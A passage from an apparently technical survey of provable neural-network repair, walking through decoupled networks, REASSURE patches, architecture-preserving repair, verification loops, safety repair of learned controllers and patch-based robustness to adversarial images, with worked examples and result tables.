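−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 0

The first line requires a to be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second output falls to −1.9, so b and c must raise it by at least 1.7. One unit of b raises it by 1.5 and one unit of c by 1, so the smallest total change uses b alone, with b = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133. The repaired outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each at the limit of its interval.

The same changes would not repair the ordinary network. Its second ReLU would become ReLU(2.133x − 1), which is active from about x = 0.47. The input 0.5 would then be on the wrong side of the border, and its output would be −0.73 instead of −0.8.

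The general method for a list of inputs is:

1. Copy the weights into an activation channel and a value channel, and choose one layer to repair.
2. For each input on the list, calculate the output and how much it changes per unit of change in each weight of that layer.
3. Write the requirement for each input as linear constraints on the weight changes.
4. Have a linear program find the smallest changes that satisfy them, measured by their sum or by the largest one.
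5. Add the changes to the value channel.

If the linear program has no solution, no such repair of that layer exists, though a repair that moves the borders or changes several layers may still exist. A linear program cannot handle changes to two layers at once because their unknowns would be multiplied together. In f, for example, changing the inner weight 2 by d and the output weight 1 by e gives (1 + e)(2 + d)x, which contains the product of d and e.

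For a list of inputs, the method also works with smooth activation functions. The value channel then replaces each function with its linear tangent at the point the activation channel computed.

The repair produces a new kind of network that, unlike an ordinary ReLU network, can compute discontinuous functions. In the repaired version of g, the output jumps from about −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it. The requirement covered only the inputs 0.5 and 1.5, so it did not rule out this jump. In a safety-critical controller, such a jump could matter more than the original fault. Sotoudeh and Thakur left the conversion into a standard network to future research, and later methods keep the original architecture.

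The exception is a repair that changes only the last layer, when no activation function follows that layer. All the earlier values are then the same in both copies, so the result is an ordinary network with new output weights.

### From single inputs to whole regions

Fixed borders also make it possible to repair a region. Suppose g has to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this range into two pieces. The repaired network is linear on each piece, so it is enough to constrain g at the ends of each. The input 1 is constrained twice, as the end of the left piece and the start of the right one, because the function may jump there.

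| Input | Output after the change | Has to lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5a | −0.8 and −0.4 |
| 1, from the left | −1 − a | −0.8 and −0.4 |
| 1, from the right | −1 − a + b + c | −0.8 and −0.4 |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c | −0.8 and −0.4 |

The first row requires a to be at least −0.2 and the second requires it to be at most −0.2. So a = −0.2, and b and c can stay at zero. The four outputs are then −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, which proves that the requirement holds for every input in the range.

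With more inputs, the pieces are polytopes, and their corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, replace the ends. The reduction needs activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU, because a curve can leave the allowed range between two corners. The allowed outputs must also form a single convex set. A requirement of the form "this output or that one" does not fit into one linear program.

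The number of corners is the main obstacle. According to results that Sotoudeh and Thakur cite, an n-dimensional region in a network with m nodes typically contains on the order of mⁿ linear regions. With 300 nodes, that is about 90,000 for a two-dimensional region and more than two trillion for a five-dimensional one. Their tool for finding the corners could handle lines in large networks and flat surfaces in medium-sized ones.

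### Three comparisons with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning in three experiments. In the first, they corrected SqueezeNet on 752 photographs of kinds it tended to get wrong, and then on smaller sets. The table gives the drawdown, which is the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs, in percentage points. Drawdown depended more on the layer chosen for repair than on the method.

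| Photographs to correct | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning (two settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

All of these repairs are provably the smallest for their layer, including those that more than halved the accuracy. Repairs to later layers consistently did better, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest starting with those layers. A user who does not want to rely on this rule has to try every layer. Repairing one layer after another for the 752 photographs took four hours and ten minutes, which was longer than fine-tuning took.

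The second experiment was the first test of region repair. A network with 88,010 parameters classified 96.5% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly but only about 20% of digits covered with artificial fog. Each region was the straight line of images from a clear digit to its foggy version, with every amount of fog in between. The repaired network had to label every image on the line correctly. For fine-tuning, Sotoudeh and Thakur took as many random images from the lines as the linear program had key points (16,024 for 100 lines).

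In the table, the first number in each cell is the drawdown on clear digits. The second is the generalisation, meaning the gain in accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images. Both are in percentage points.

| Lines | Provable repair, layer 2 | Provable repair, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, larger steps | Fine-tuning, smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
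| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

Fine-tuning with larger steps worked very badly. With 50 lines it never finished, and it left a network hardly better than guessing. This supports Sotoudeh and Thakur's complaint that fine-tuning depends heavily on its settings. But with smaller steps and at least 25 lines, fine-tuning generalised best. With 100 lines it raised accuracy on foggy digits to about 80%, compared with 65.5% for the better of the two provable repairs. It took 1.6 seconds, while the provable repairs took 18 seconds and 11 minutes.

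Fine-tuning has an advantage of 14 points with 100 lines, and its drawdown of 3.2 points is higher than for a repair of layer 2 but lower than for a repair of layer 3. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the advantage as slight and say that it comes with higher drawdown, but their own numbers don't support this. For someone who mainly wants a network that recognizes foggy digits, well-chosen fine-tuning was the better method here, though provable repair was better with only ten examples. Only provable repair guarantees the label along each line, and that guarantee covers 100 particular digits and one kind of fog.

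The third experiment returned to N₂,₉ and requirement 8. The requirement covers a five-dimensional region, too large for the tool, so Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random two-dimensional slices that contained counterexamples. Requirement 8 also allows either of two answers, "clear of conflict" or weak left, so they required whichever one the original network had favoured at each key point. Any network that satisfies this stricter condition on the slices also satisfies requirement 8 there.

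The repair took 21.2 seconds for more than 150,000 key points, and solving the linear program took only seven of those seconds. Solving it for each layer proved that only the last layer could be repaired this way. Since the repair changed only that layer, the result is still an ordinary ReLU network. To measure side effects, Sotoudeh and Thakur used 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly and the same number of counterexamples from outside the ten slices.

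| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning | Cautious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the ten slices | None (proved) | 181 sampled points | 10 to 50 sampled points |
| Correct inputs that became wrong | 0 of 5,466 | 650 of 5,466 | Less than 1% |
| Other counterexamples still wrong | 290 of 5,466 | 216 of 5,466 | None, for the last two layers |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes | Under 3 seconds |

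Ordinary fine-tuning made the slices worse than they were in the original network, which had made only three errors on the sampled points. The cautious version, which changes one layer and stops early, is a stronger alternative. When it changed one of the last two layers, it corrected all the other counterexamples and did little damage elsewhere, but it introduced errors on the slices.

Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected 150,000 key points in under 30 seconds, and they contrast this with the three inputs that Goldberger and colleagues had corrected in several days. But the two groups were trying to prove different things. Goldberger and colleagues spent those days trying to prove requirement 8 for the entire five-dimensional region, while Sotoudeh and Thakur proved it on ten flat slices. Both groups changed only the last layer, which a linear program can do quickly. The slices have no volume in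 a five-dimensional space, so almost all the situations an aircraft could meet lie outside them. A check of the whole region would fail, because Sotoudeh and Thakur's repaired network still gives the wrong advice on 290 of the known counterexamples.

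## Since 2021: local patches, repair loops and networks that control machines

Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 region repair method changes only one layer, may make the network's function jump, and in practice handles regions of at most two dimensions. Other researchers have tried to overcome these limits by adding a patch to the network, putting more constraints into the linear program, or alternating repair and verification. Two papers from November 2026 deal with controllers, whose outputs affect the inputs they receive next. Nearly all of this work aims at "local" repairs, but "local" can mean small changes to the weights, changes for only a few inputs, or small changes in behaviour.

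### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li leave the original weights alone. Their method, REASSURE, builds a small second network, called a patch, and adds its output to the original one:

1. Run the network on the faulty input and record which ReLUs are active. This pattern gives a list of linear inequalities that describe the linear region around the input.
2. Solve a linear program for a linear correction p(x) that brings every output in the region within the allowed limits. The program makes the largest correction anywhere in the region as small as possible.
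3. Build a support network g(x) that equals 1 throughout the region and falls to 0 just outside it. A setting γ controls how fast it falls: g is 0 for any input that breaks one of the inequalities by 1/γ or more.
4. Combine the two into the patch h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K), where K is at least as large as the size of p(x) for any input.

Inside the region g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch equals p(x). Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input and the patch is zero. The patched network is still an ordinary ReLU network, and its output has no jumps.

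The two-ReLU function f must stay at or below 3.5 for x from 0 to 3, but it breaks this requirement in the region from 1 to 3, where f(x) = x + 1. Since f(3) has to fall from 4 to 3.5, any correction must reach a size of at least 0.5 somewhere in this region. One of several corrections that achieve this minimum is to add p(x) = 0.25 − 0.25x in this region only, which leaves f unchanged below x = 1. Because p is zero at x = 1, the result is the same function as changing the output weight from −1 to −1.25.

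Another is p(x) = −0.5, which is equally good by the linear program's measure and turns f into x + 0.5 on the region. The output at x = 1 is then 1.5 instead of 2, so the patch has to connect it to the unchanged function on the left. With γ = 10, the output falls from 1.8 at x = 0.9 to 1.5 at x = 1. With γ = 100, it falls from 1.98 at x = 0.99 to the same 1.5. A larger γ makes the patch more local but the function steeper at the border. Fu and Li criticise decoupled networks because their output can jump, and the output of a patch with a large γ comes close to jumping too.

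REASSURE uses the duality of linear programs, so it does not have to list a region's corners the way Sotoudeh and Thakur did. It proves an upper limit over a region by finding multiples of the region's inequalities that add up to that limit. For f, multiplying x ≤ 3 by 0.75 gives 0.75x ≤ 2.25, so 0.75x + 1.25 never exceeds 3.5 on the region. The multiples become extra unknowns in the linear program, one set for each limit, so the method also works for images with 784 pixels.

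Fu and Li prove that a patch exists for every faulty input, provided the allowed outputs form a single convex set. They also prove that regions that do not border the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, that correct neighbours stay correct, and that no other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum change in output. These three results hold only if γ is large enough. Fu and Li prove that a sufficient value exists but leave calculating one to future research. If someone sets γ to 10 without such a calculation, the patched region is still proven correct, but they need a verifier to be sure about its neighbours.

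The table gives accuracy on ordinary inputs after repair. The earlier provable method is the one by Goldberger and colleagues for the watermarks and the decoupled network for the rest.

| Repair task | Before | REASSURE | Earlier provable method | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 misclassified digits | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 100 watermarks | 96.8% | 96.8% | 5.1% | – |
| 87 regions of an aircraft network | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | – |
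| 50 misclassified photographs | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% |

The digits in the first row came from the test set on which Fu and Li then measured accuracy. That set has 10,000 digits, so correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by one point, which accounts for the whole gain. Repairs of 10, 20 and 50 digits fit the same pattern, with accuracies of 98.1%, 98.2% and 98.5%. The patches apparently corrected the digits on the list and hardly any others. They therefore had excellent locality but almost no generalisation, probably because a linear region in 784 dimensions is so small that no other test digit falls into it. This weakness matters more for patches against adversarial attacks, because those patches have to work on unseen inputs.

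The aircraft network is a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. It should advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. REASSURE patched all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the decoupled network. Fu and Li also checked 79 correct regions for side effects and found that none had become faulty. This was a lenient test, since those regions describe an aircraft approaching from the right, far from any patch. Each patch adds 66 parameters on average, so the 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network has.

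For the photographs, Fu and Li used a version of AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. Patches that start from the pixels would have added some 500 million parameters on average, so they started the patches at a late hidden layer, which added only 500,000. Such a patch covers a region of features, so it may also change the labels of photographs that look quite different from the faulty one but have similar features. REASSURE's repairs are therefore local only in the features for photographs, although they are local in the inputs for digits and aircraft. It still lost far less accuracy than the decoupled network. Retraining with the full training data gave slightly higher accuracy, 82.1%, but corrected only 96% of the 50 photographs.

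### Keeping the original architecture

Decoupled networks and patches both add parameters and change the architecture, which can be a problem for hardware or verifiers built for standard networks. Thakur and three colleagues later found a way to repair regions by changing only the existing parameters, described in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023).

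The user describes a region by its corners. Tao and colleagues add constraints to the linear program that require each ReLU to be active at all the corners or inactive at all of them, instead of fixing the borders between linear regions with a second copy of the weights. The network is then linear on the whole region, so outputs that are correct at the corners are correct everywhere between them. To change several layers without multiplying unknowns together, the method changes the weights of one layer and only the constants of later ones.

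For f, the corners of the range from 0 to 3 are 0 and 3. The second ReLU is inactive at 0 and active at 3, so f is not linear between them. Raising that ReLU's constant from −1 to 0 makes it active on the whole range and turns f into 2x − x = x. The outputs at the corners are then 0 and 3, which proves that f meets the requirement. But f(1) falls from 2 to 1, twice the change needed to meet the requirement. Dividing the range at x = 1 and constraining each half separately would let f keep its bend, but would require more constraints.

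This method works best for regions with few corners. A box around a five-input situation in ACAS Xu has 32 corners, while a box around a 784-pixel digit has 2⁷⁸⁴. The repair meets the first two demands: it is provably correct on the region and covers every input in it. The repair is local in the weights it changes, but the network uses the new weights for every input, so outputs far from the region can change, and only testing can show by how much.

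### Find a violation, remove it, verify again

Patches and corner constraints are impractical when a requirement covers a large region with many linear pieces. The older alternative is a loop that searches for a counterexample, changes the network to remove it and searches again. Goldberger and colleagues used such a loop on an ACAS Xu network and gave up after several days. Boetius and colleagues examined whether these loops are guaranteed to end.

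They treat repair as a problem in robust optimisation, which looks for the best choice that satisfies a constraint for every possible value of some uncertain quantity. An engineer might look for the cheapest bridge that withstands every wind up to a certain speed. In a repair, the choice is the network's parameters θ and the uncertain quantity is the input x:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

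J measures what the repair should preserve, for example with the error on the training data or the distance from the old weights. The function s is zero or positive when the output is allowed and negative when it is not. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces them with a finite list:

1. Find the parameters that minimise J while satisfying the constraint for every input on the list, which is empty at first.
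2. Use a verifier to find the input in the region that breaks the requirement most.
3. If no input breaks it, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, its result is the best possible repair by the chosen measure. The list contains only some of the constraints, so the best solution for the list is at least as good as the best solution for all of them. When it happens to satisfy all of them, nothing better exists. (If step 1 finds only a local minimum, as training usually does, the result is also only a local minimum.)

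When only the output weights of f can change and J is the total weight change, the loop ends after one repair. The worst violation is at x = 3, where the output is 4. The smallest change that corrects it lowers the first output weight from 1 to 11/12, which leaves no violations. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for some simple models, but for neural networks they have only negative results and an open question.

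| Model and requirement | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression and other linear models, on a bounded region with flat faces | Yes |
| A single ReLU or logistic node, with every input in a fixed range | Yes |
| A neural network, on a bounded region | Unknown |
| A neural network, on an unbounded region | No |
| A verifier that returns any counterexample instead of the worst | No, even for linear regression |

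Both positive results hold because a linear function or a single node always has a worst violation at a corner of a region with flat faces. The region has finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of inputs to add. In a network with several ReLUs, the worst violation can lie at a bend inside the region, and the bend can move whenever the weights change. Practical repairs, including those of ACAS Xu networks, fall under the unsolved case. The negative result for unbounded regions is less troubling because real sensor readings and pixel values are bounded. The examples behind it are also artificial, since one uses an unusual architecture and another allows only one parameter to change.

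The last row of the table matters more, because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose the verifier for f returns x = 2.75 instead of the worst input. The smallest repair lowers f(2.75) to exactly 3.5, and every x above 2.75 still fails. The verifier may then return 2.8, 2.825 and so on, halving the remaining distance to 2.85 each time. In that case the loop never ends and never repairs f(3), although a single correction at x = 3 would have been enough.

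Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier to return either the first counterexample it found or the worst one. They used both versions to repair 34 ACAS Xu networks and to make a digit classifier robust around 50 groups of 25 images, for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. Using the worst counterexample usually reduced the number of rounds, but finding it took so long that the whole repair was slower in most cases. Some repairs failed because they ran out of time or because the program could not remove a counterexample, but none showed the very long series of rounds that an endless loop would produce.

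The ACAS Xu repairs enforced requirement 2, which forbids behaviour that Katz and colleagues had reported as acceptable, but this is not a problem in a test of speed.

The search can be faster still with a falsifier, such as an adversarial attack, which looks for counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. On the digit classifier, an attack that repeats small gradient steps was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Boetius and colleagues used it until it found no more counterexamples and then turned to the verifier, which often found others over several further rounds. The same attack generally found no counterexamples in the ACAS Xu networks. A different falsifier found some about ten times as fast as the verifier, but it sometimes led to more rounds and made the final checks slower. An incomplete search can therefore save time, as long as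 a complete verifier makes the last check.

Where the theory applies, it can make the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues also repaired linear regression models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000. Each model has one input, so the region for each constraint has only two corners, and the researchers could give a solver all the constraints at once. When they allowed an error of 100 positions, 72% of the models met the specification after repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier repair loops. The solver is exact, so no repair of the remaining 28% would meet the specification with the small margin they required.

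If the loop ends, the repair satisfies the first two demands, because the last check proves the requirement for the whole region. The loop does not guarantee locality in any of the three senses. The usual version may change every parameter, and it protects other inputs only as far as J measures them. The loop's running time is also unpredictable, because the number of rounds a network will need is not known in advance.

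### When one action changes the next situation

All the repairs so far treat each input separately. A controller reads a machine's state, chooses an action, and then must choose again from the state that results. By the time its output is obviously wrong, it may be too late for any other output to help.

For example, a car is 7 metres from a wall and moves 3 metres per step. In each step the controller either keeps the speed or brakes, which lowers the speed by 1 before the car moves. If it keeps the speed twice, the car is 1 metre from the wall. Repairing the next action can't prevent a crash, because the car would still move 2 metres if it braked. The controller has to brake one step earlier, at 4 metres. If it then keeps braking, the car moves 2 metres, then 1 metre, and stops 1 metre from the wall.

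In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) automate this reasoning with a method called ReachECO. It builds on reachability analysis, which starts from a set of possible initial states and calculates, step by step, boxes that contain every state the machine could reach and possibly some it could not. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe.

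ReachECO works for controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and choose one action per cell. Kresse and colleagues use a type that gradient descent can train but that runs as a digital circuit. The circuit consists mainly of lookup tables, each of which stores the answers to all 64 combinations of six yes-or-no inputs. As in Guidotti and Leofante's experiments of 2019, the network is replaced by something simpler to make repair feasible, though here the simplification comes before training. The repair has five steps:

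1. Calculate the reachable boxes one step at a time until the controller's action in some box could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Search for another action in that box after which every possible next box also has a safe action.
3. If there is none, go back one step and search for an action that stays safe for one step longer. States from which no action can prevent a failure go on a list of lost states, which later searches also avoid.
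4. Collect all the safe alternatives found so far, and let a solver choose one action per cell that is compatible with all of them and preferably close to the original.
5. Repeat the reachability analysis from the first step that the changes affect.

Steps 3 and 4 are the main additions to earlier repair loops. The solver is needed because two dangerous situations may require different actions in the same cell. If those requirements conflict, ReachECO looks further back for a correction.

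Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure ends, which nobody has proved for ordinary networks on bounded regions. The proof relies on there being finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and on a solver that finds a combination whenever one exists. If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for the whole period analysed, or for all time if the set of reachable boxes stops growing. It may instead find no repair, but with an exhaustive search this happens only if no safe choice of actions exists within the over-approximation.

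The repair is a circuit that recognises the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the output. The correction is exactly zero outside these cells. REASSURE needs a steep transition at the edge of a patch to keep the function continuous, but this controller's output already jumps from cell to cell, so the patch can end exactly at the border.

### Three test systems

The first test was a cruise control system that must keep a car from hitting the one ahead. Its two variables are the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for it and compared ReachECO with fine-tuning and with REASSURE patches. In some runs the method received the exact set of lost states, from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision. In the others it received only the definition of a collision.

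| Method | Information | Time | Actions changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Collision only | 19 seconds | 12.6% | Yes |
| ReachECO | Lost states | 2 seconds | 8.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | Lost states | 25 seconds | 96.9% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Lost states | 1,760 seconds | 47.8% | Yes |
| REASSURE patches, ReLU network | Lost states | 88 seconds | 1.2% | Could not be checked |
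| Fine-tuning by reward, ReLU network | Collision only | 47 seconds | 41.4% | No |

ReachECO succeeded for all five controllers, and the proofs cover all future time. The average reward, the score used in training, rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so in this case repair also improved performance. The patch used only 211 lookup tables in the first row and 129 in the second. The repair changed one action in eight, which is a lot for a repair described as local, even though the changes lie close to the boundary of the lost states.

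The REASSURE patches changed much less, partly because that network was safer to begin with. But Kresse and colleagues could not prove the patched network safe, because their verifier does not support its architecture. This is a practical reason to keep the original architecture or to use a patch in a form the verifier already handles.

The 19-second result also relied on human knowledge, because the search in those runs tried only full braking, which a human knows to be the safest action for a car. With 11 possible actions and a maximum distance of 30 instead of 100, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average without recording lost states and 29 seconds when it recorded them. Over the longer distance, it would have had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which was not feasible with all 11 actions.

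The second system was a spacecraft that had to dock without approaching too fast. Kresse and colleagues say that no entrant in a 2025 verification competition could prove safety for the task's full range of starting positions. They used a larger range and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it had docked in every case.

| Controller | Safe in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Time |
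|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

Changing the 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, repaired a controller that had failed in about a quarter of the simulations. The patch took roughly 6,400 lookup tables. A simpler method, which corrects every cell that could lead into danger whether or not the spacecraft can reach it, would have needed at least 120,000. The type of controller partly explains the success on a task that the competition entrants could not complete. Controller 2 needed no repair, only a proof, and such proofs are easier when each cell has a single fixed action.

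The third system is a car that steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no accident in 1,000 simulated drives, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the analysis. The simulations hardly ever reached some of these cells, so they may have missed rare accidents there. Alternatively, the over-approximation may have produced a false alarm, like the spurious counterexamples of 2010. If so, the repair changed a safe controller only to make the proof succeed, which may still be reasonable because it affected so few cells.

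ReachECO changes the network's output only for inputs in the cells it repairs. Its effect on behaviour over time is harder to limit, because one changed action sends the machine into different states, so its later actions also differ, even in cells the repair left unchanged. The proof covers every path from the chosen starting states, far more than a list of repaired inputs, but it depends on a correct mathematical model of the machine. The greatest weakness is efficiency. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few variables and call scaling to more variables the most important challenge.

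### Repairing the proof before the controller

A controller can also need repair because its surroundings have changed. For example, a rock falling onto a mining robot's route can invalidate the proof that the robot is safe at that site. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) first try to repair the proof and change the controller only if that fails.

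The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative for every starting state.
- B is positive for every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the controller leads to a next state where B is at most λ·B(x), with λ between 0 and 1.

The third condition means B can never rise from zero or below to a positive value, so the machine can never reach an unsafe state.

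Suppose a controller halves the position x in each step, starts between 0.8 and 1, and must never reach 3 or more. The function B(x) = x² − 4 with λ = 1/4 is a valid certificate. Then an obstacle appears between 1.5 and 1.8, where B is negative, so the certificate no longer proves safety. The controller is still safe because it only moves towards zero, and replacing the certificate with x² − 2 restores the proof without changing the controller. If the obstacle appears between 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the first step leads into it from every starting position, so no certificate can exist and the controller has to change.

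Lv and colleagues use a neural network as the certificate. They draw a box around the new obstacle, keep the old controller and certificate outside it, and look for new ones inside:

1. Take an existing certificate and recalculate only its last layer with a linear program, leaving the controller fixed.
2. If no solution exists, adjust the controller by gradient descent to reduce the remaining violations, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
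3. If this takes too long, retrain both the controller and the certificate, but only inside the box.

A final check makes sure that B also behaves correctly when the machine enters or leaves the box.

The linear program contains slack, as Guidotti and Leofante's did in 2019, but here a repair counts as successful only when the total slack is zero. The slack measures how far the program is from a solution.

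The method places a grid over the box so that finitely many constraints can cover a continuous set of states. Suppose B can change by at most L per unit of distance and every state is within η of a grid point. Then a condition that holds at the grid points with a margin of L·η holds everywhere. This avoids the repeated search for counterexamples, but the grid grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need ten billion.

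Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control tasks, including a pendulum and a car that has to climb out of a valley. They added five obstacles to each task, one after another, and the method restored the proof in all 20 cases.

| Task | First obstacle | How it was solved | Later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 seconds | Controller adjusted | 14 to 15 seconds |
| B2 | 50 seconds | Controller adjusted | 54 seconds, then 11 each |
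| Car in a valley | 322 seconds | Retrained inside the box | 28 to 29 seconds |
| Pendulum | 932 seconds | Retrained inside the box | 83 to 86 seconds |

Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from these three, where the method was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast as retraining.

The method tries to repair the certificate before it changes the controller, but repairing the certificate alone was never enough for the first obstacle in any task. It was enough for 15 of the 16 later obstacles, but those repairs started from a certificate and controller already adapted to an earlier obstacle. When Lv and colleagues tried repairing only the certificate, starting from the original each time, this worked for only six of the 20 obstacles, and for none with the pendulum or the car.

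"Local" here means inside a box of states around the obstacle. By default the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's size on every side, so with two variables it has 25 times the obstacle's area. When the margin was only 0.6 times the default, the box left too little room and the repair failed in all four tasks. The controller's actions outside the box stay exactly the same, but the machine's path there may still change. After five obstacles the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's, though some loss is unavoidable with more obstacles to avoid.

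Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield, which monitors the controller while it runs and replaces dangerous actions. In 200 runs of task B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times, took 573 seconds in total and succeeded in 97% of the runs. The repaired controller succeeded in all of them, and the three repairs together took 96 seconds. A shield is still better for an obstacle that soon disappears, since a repair is worthwhile only if the robot meets the same obstacle many times. The repair also requires the obstacle's exact position. If the position is only approximate, Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe area by the possible error, which leaves the robot less room to pass.

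## Since 2024: repair against adversarial attacks, backdoors and bias

In 2019, Guidotti and Leofante attacked their repaired image classifiers again, and the new attacks succeeded. Newer methods repair a network on whole neighbourhoods of images, and for small networks they can prove that no attack inside a neighbourhood succeeds. For all other images, the only evidence is measurements, and some of these are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

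### From one altered image to a neighbourhood

If a specification lists particular altered images, an attacker can run the attack again on the repaired network and get different ones. The newer repairs instead require local robustness, meaning that every image within ε per pixel of a given picture must keep its label. This requirement covers such images whichever attack produces them, including attacks unknown at the time of the repair.

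The linear classifier of 3s and 7s, with 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, illustrates such a repair. A picture of a 3 has a score of −2, and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel can move the score by up to 3.92 either way. Scores in this neighbourhood therefore range from −5.92 to 1.92, and the classifier labels images with positive scores "7". A patch that subtracts 2 from every score in the neighbourhood lowers the maximum to −0.08, so the classifier labels all of these images "3".

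The proof covers only images inside the neighbourhood, and an image falls outside if even one pixel differs by more than 0.05. The proof does not cover another person's 3, because its strokes are in slightly different places and many of its pixels therefore differ by far more than that.

A repair also cannot extend the requirement to all images. The label has to change somewhere between a 3 and a 7, and two images on either side of that border can be arbitrarily close together. "Global" robustness can therefore only mean robustness around realistic images, which nobody has defined mathematically.

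### A patch for each neighbourhood

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, train a separate patch for every neighbourhood. They call the method PatchPro (AdvRepair in an earlier version). It leaves the original network unchanged and works as follows:

1. Store each picture that an attack managed to alter successfully, and define a neighbourhood of radius ε around it.
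2. Give each neighbourhood a small patch network whose output is added to the original scores. In most of the experiments the patch has a single linear layer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far any wrong label's score could exceed the right one's in the neighbourhood. The verifier DeepPoly does this by bounding each node between two linear functions of earlier nodes, which is an over-approximation.
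4. Adjust the patch by gradient descent to lower these limits. Once all of them are below zero, the neighbourhood is provably safe.
5. If this fails, split the neighbourhood in two, which tightens the limits, and continue training.

When the network is in use, an indicator compares each input with the stored pictures and switches on the matching patch. A PatchPro patch can cover a neighbourhood that contains many linear regions, while a REASSURE patch covers one.

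Chi and colleagues tested PatchPro on three classifiers of handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,000 neighbourhoods and an ε of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. In every test, it proved all the neighbourhoods safe without losing accuracy, and it took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on the repaired networks. The table shows the results for a convolutional network with 200 repaired digits and an ε of 0.1. TRADES is an adversarial training method, and CARE searches for new weights for the neurons it identifies as faulty.

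| Method | Original altered digits corrected | Same digits, safe from new attack | Test digits, safe from new attack | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled network | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Architecture-preserving repair | 100% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0.3 | 179 seconds |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,801 seconds |
| CARE | 0% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 2.8 | 8 seconds |
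| TRADES | 91.5% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 0.4 | 18 seconds |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 0 | 75 seconds |

The first three methods come with proofs and corrected all 200 altered digits, but almost none of those digits withstood a new attack. Repairs failed in the same way in 2019. In 784 dimensions, these methods could repair only the altered images themselves or the tiny linear regions around them, and the new attack found nearby images that the network still misclassified.

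PatchPro's proof holds against the new attack, but a simple filter would give the same guarantee without training any patches. The indicator already has to detect that an input lies near a stored picture, so the filter could just return that picture's label.

The result on unseen test digits is more doubtful. No patch exists for these, so PatchPro takes the label that the original network gives the clean picture and adds the outputs of all patches made for that label. It then uses the same patches for every altered version of the picture. The defence therefore depends on the network's label for the clean picture, but a deployed system would receive only the altered one.

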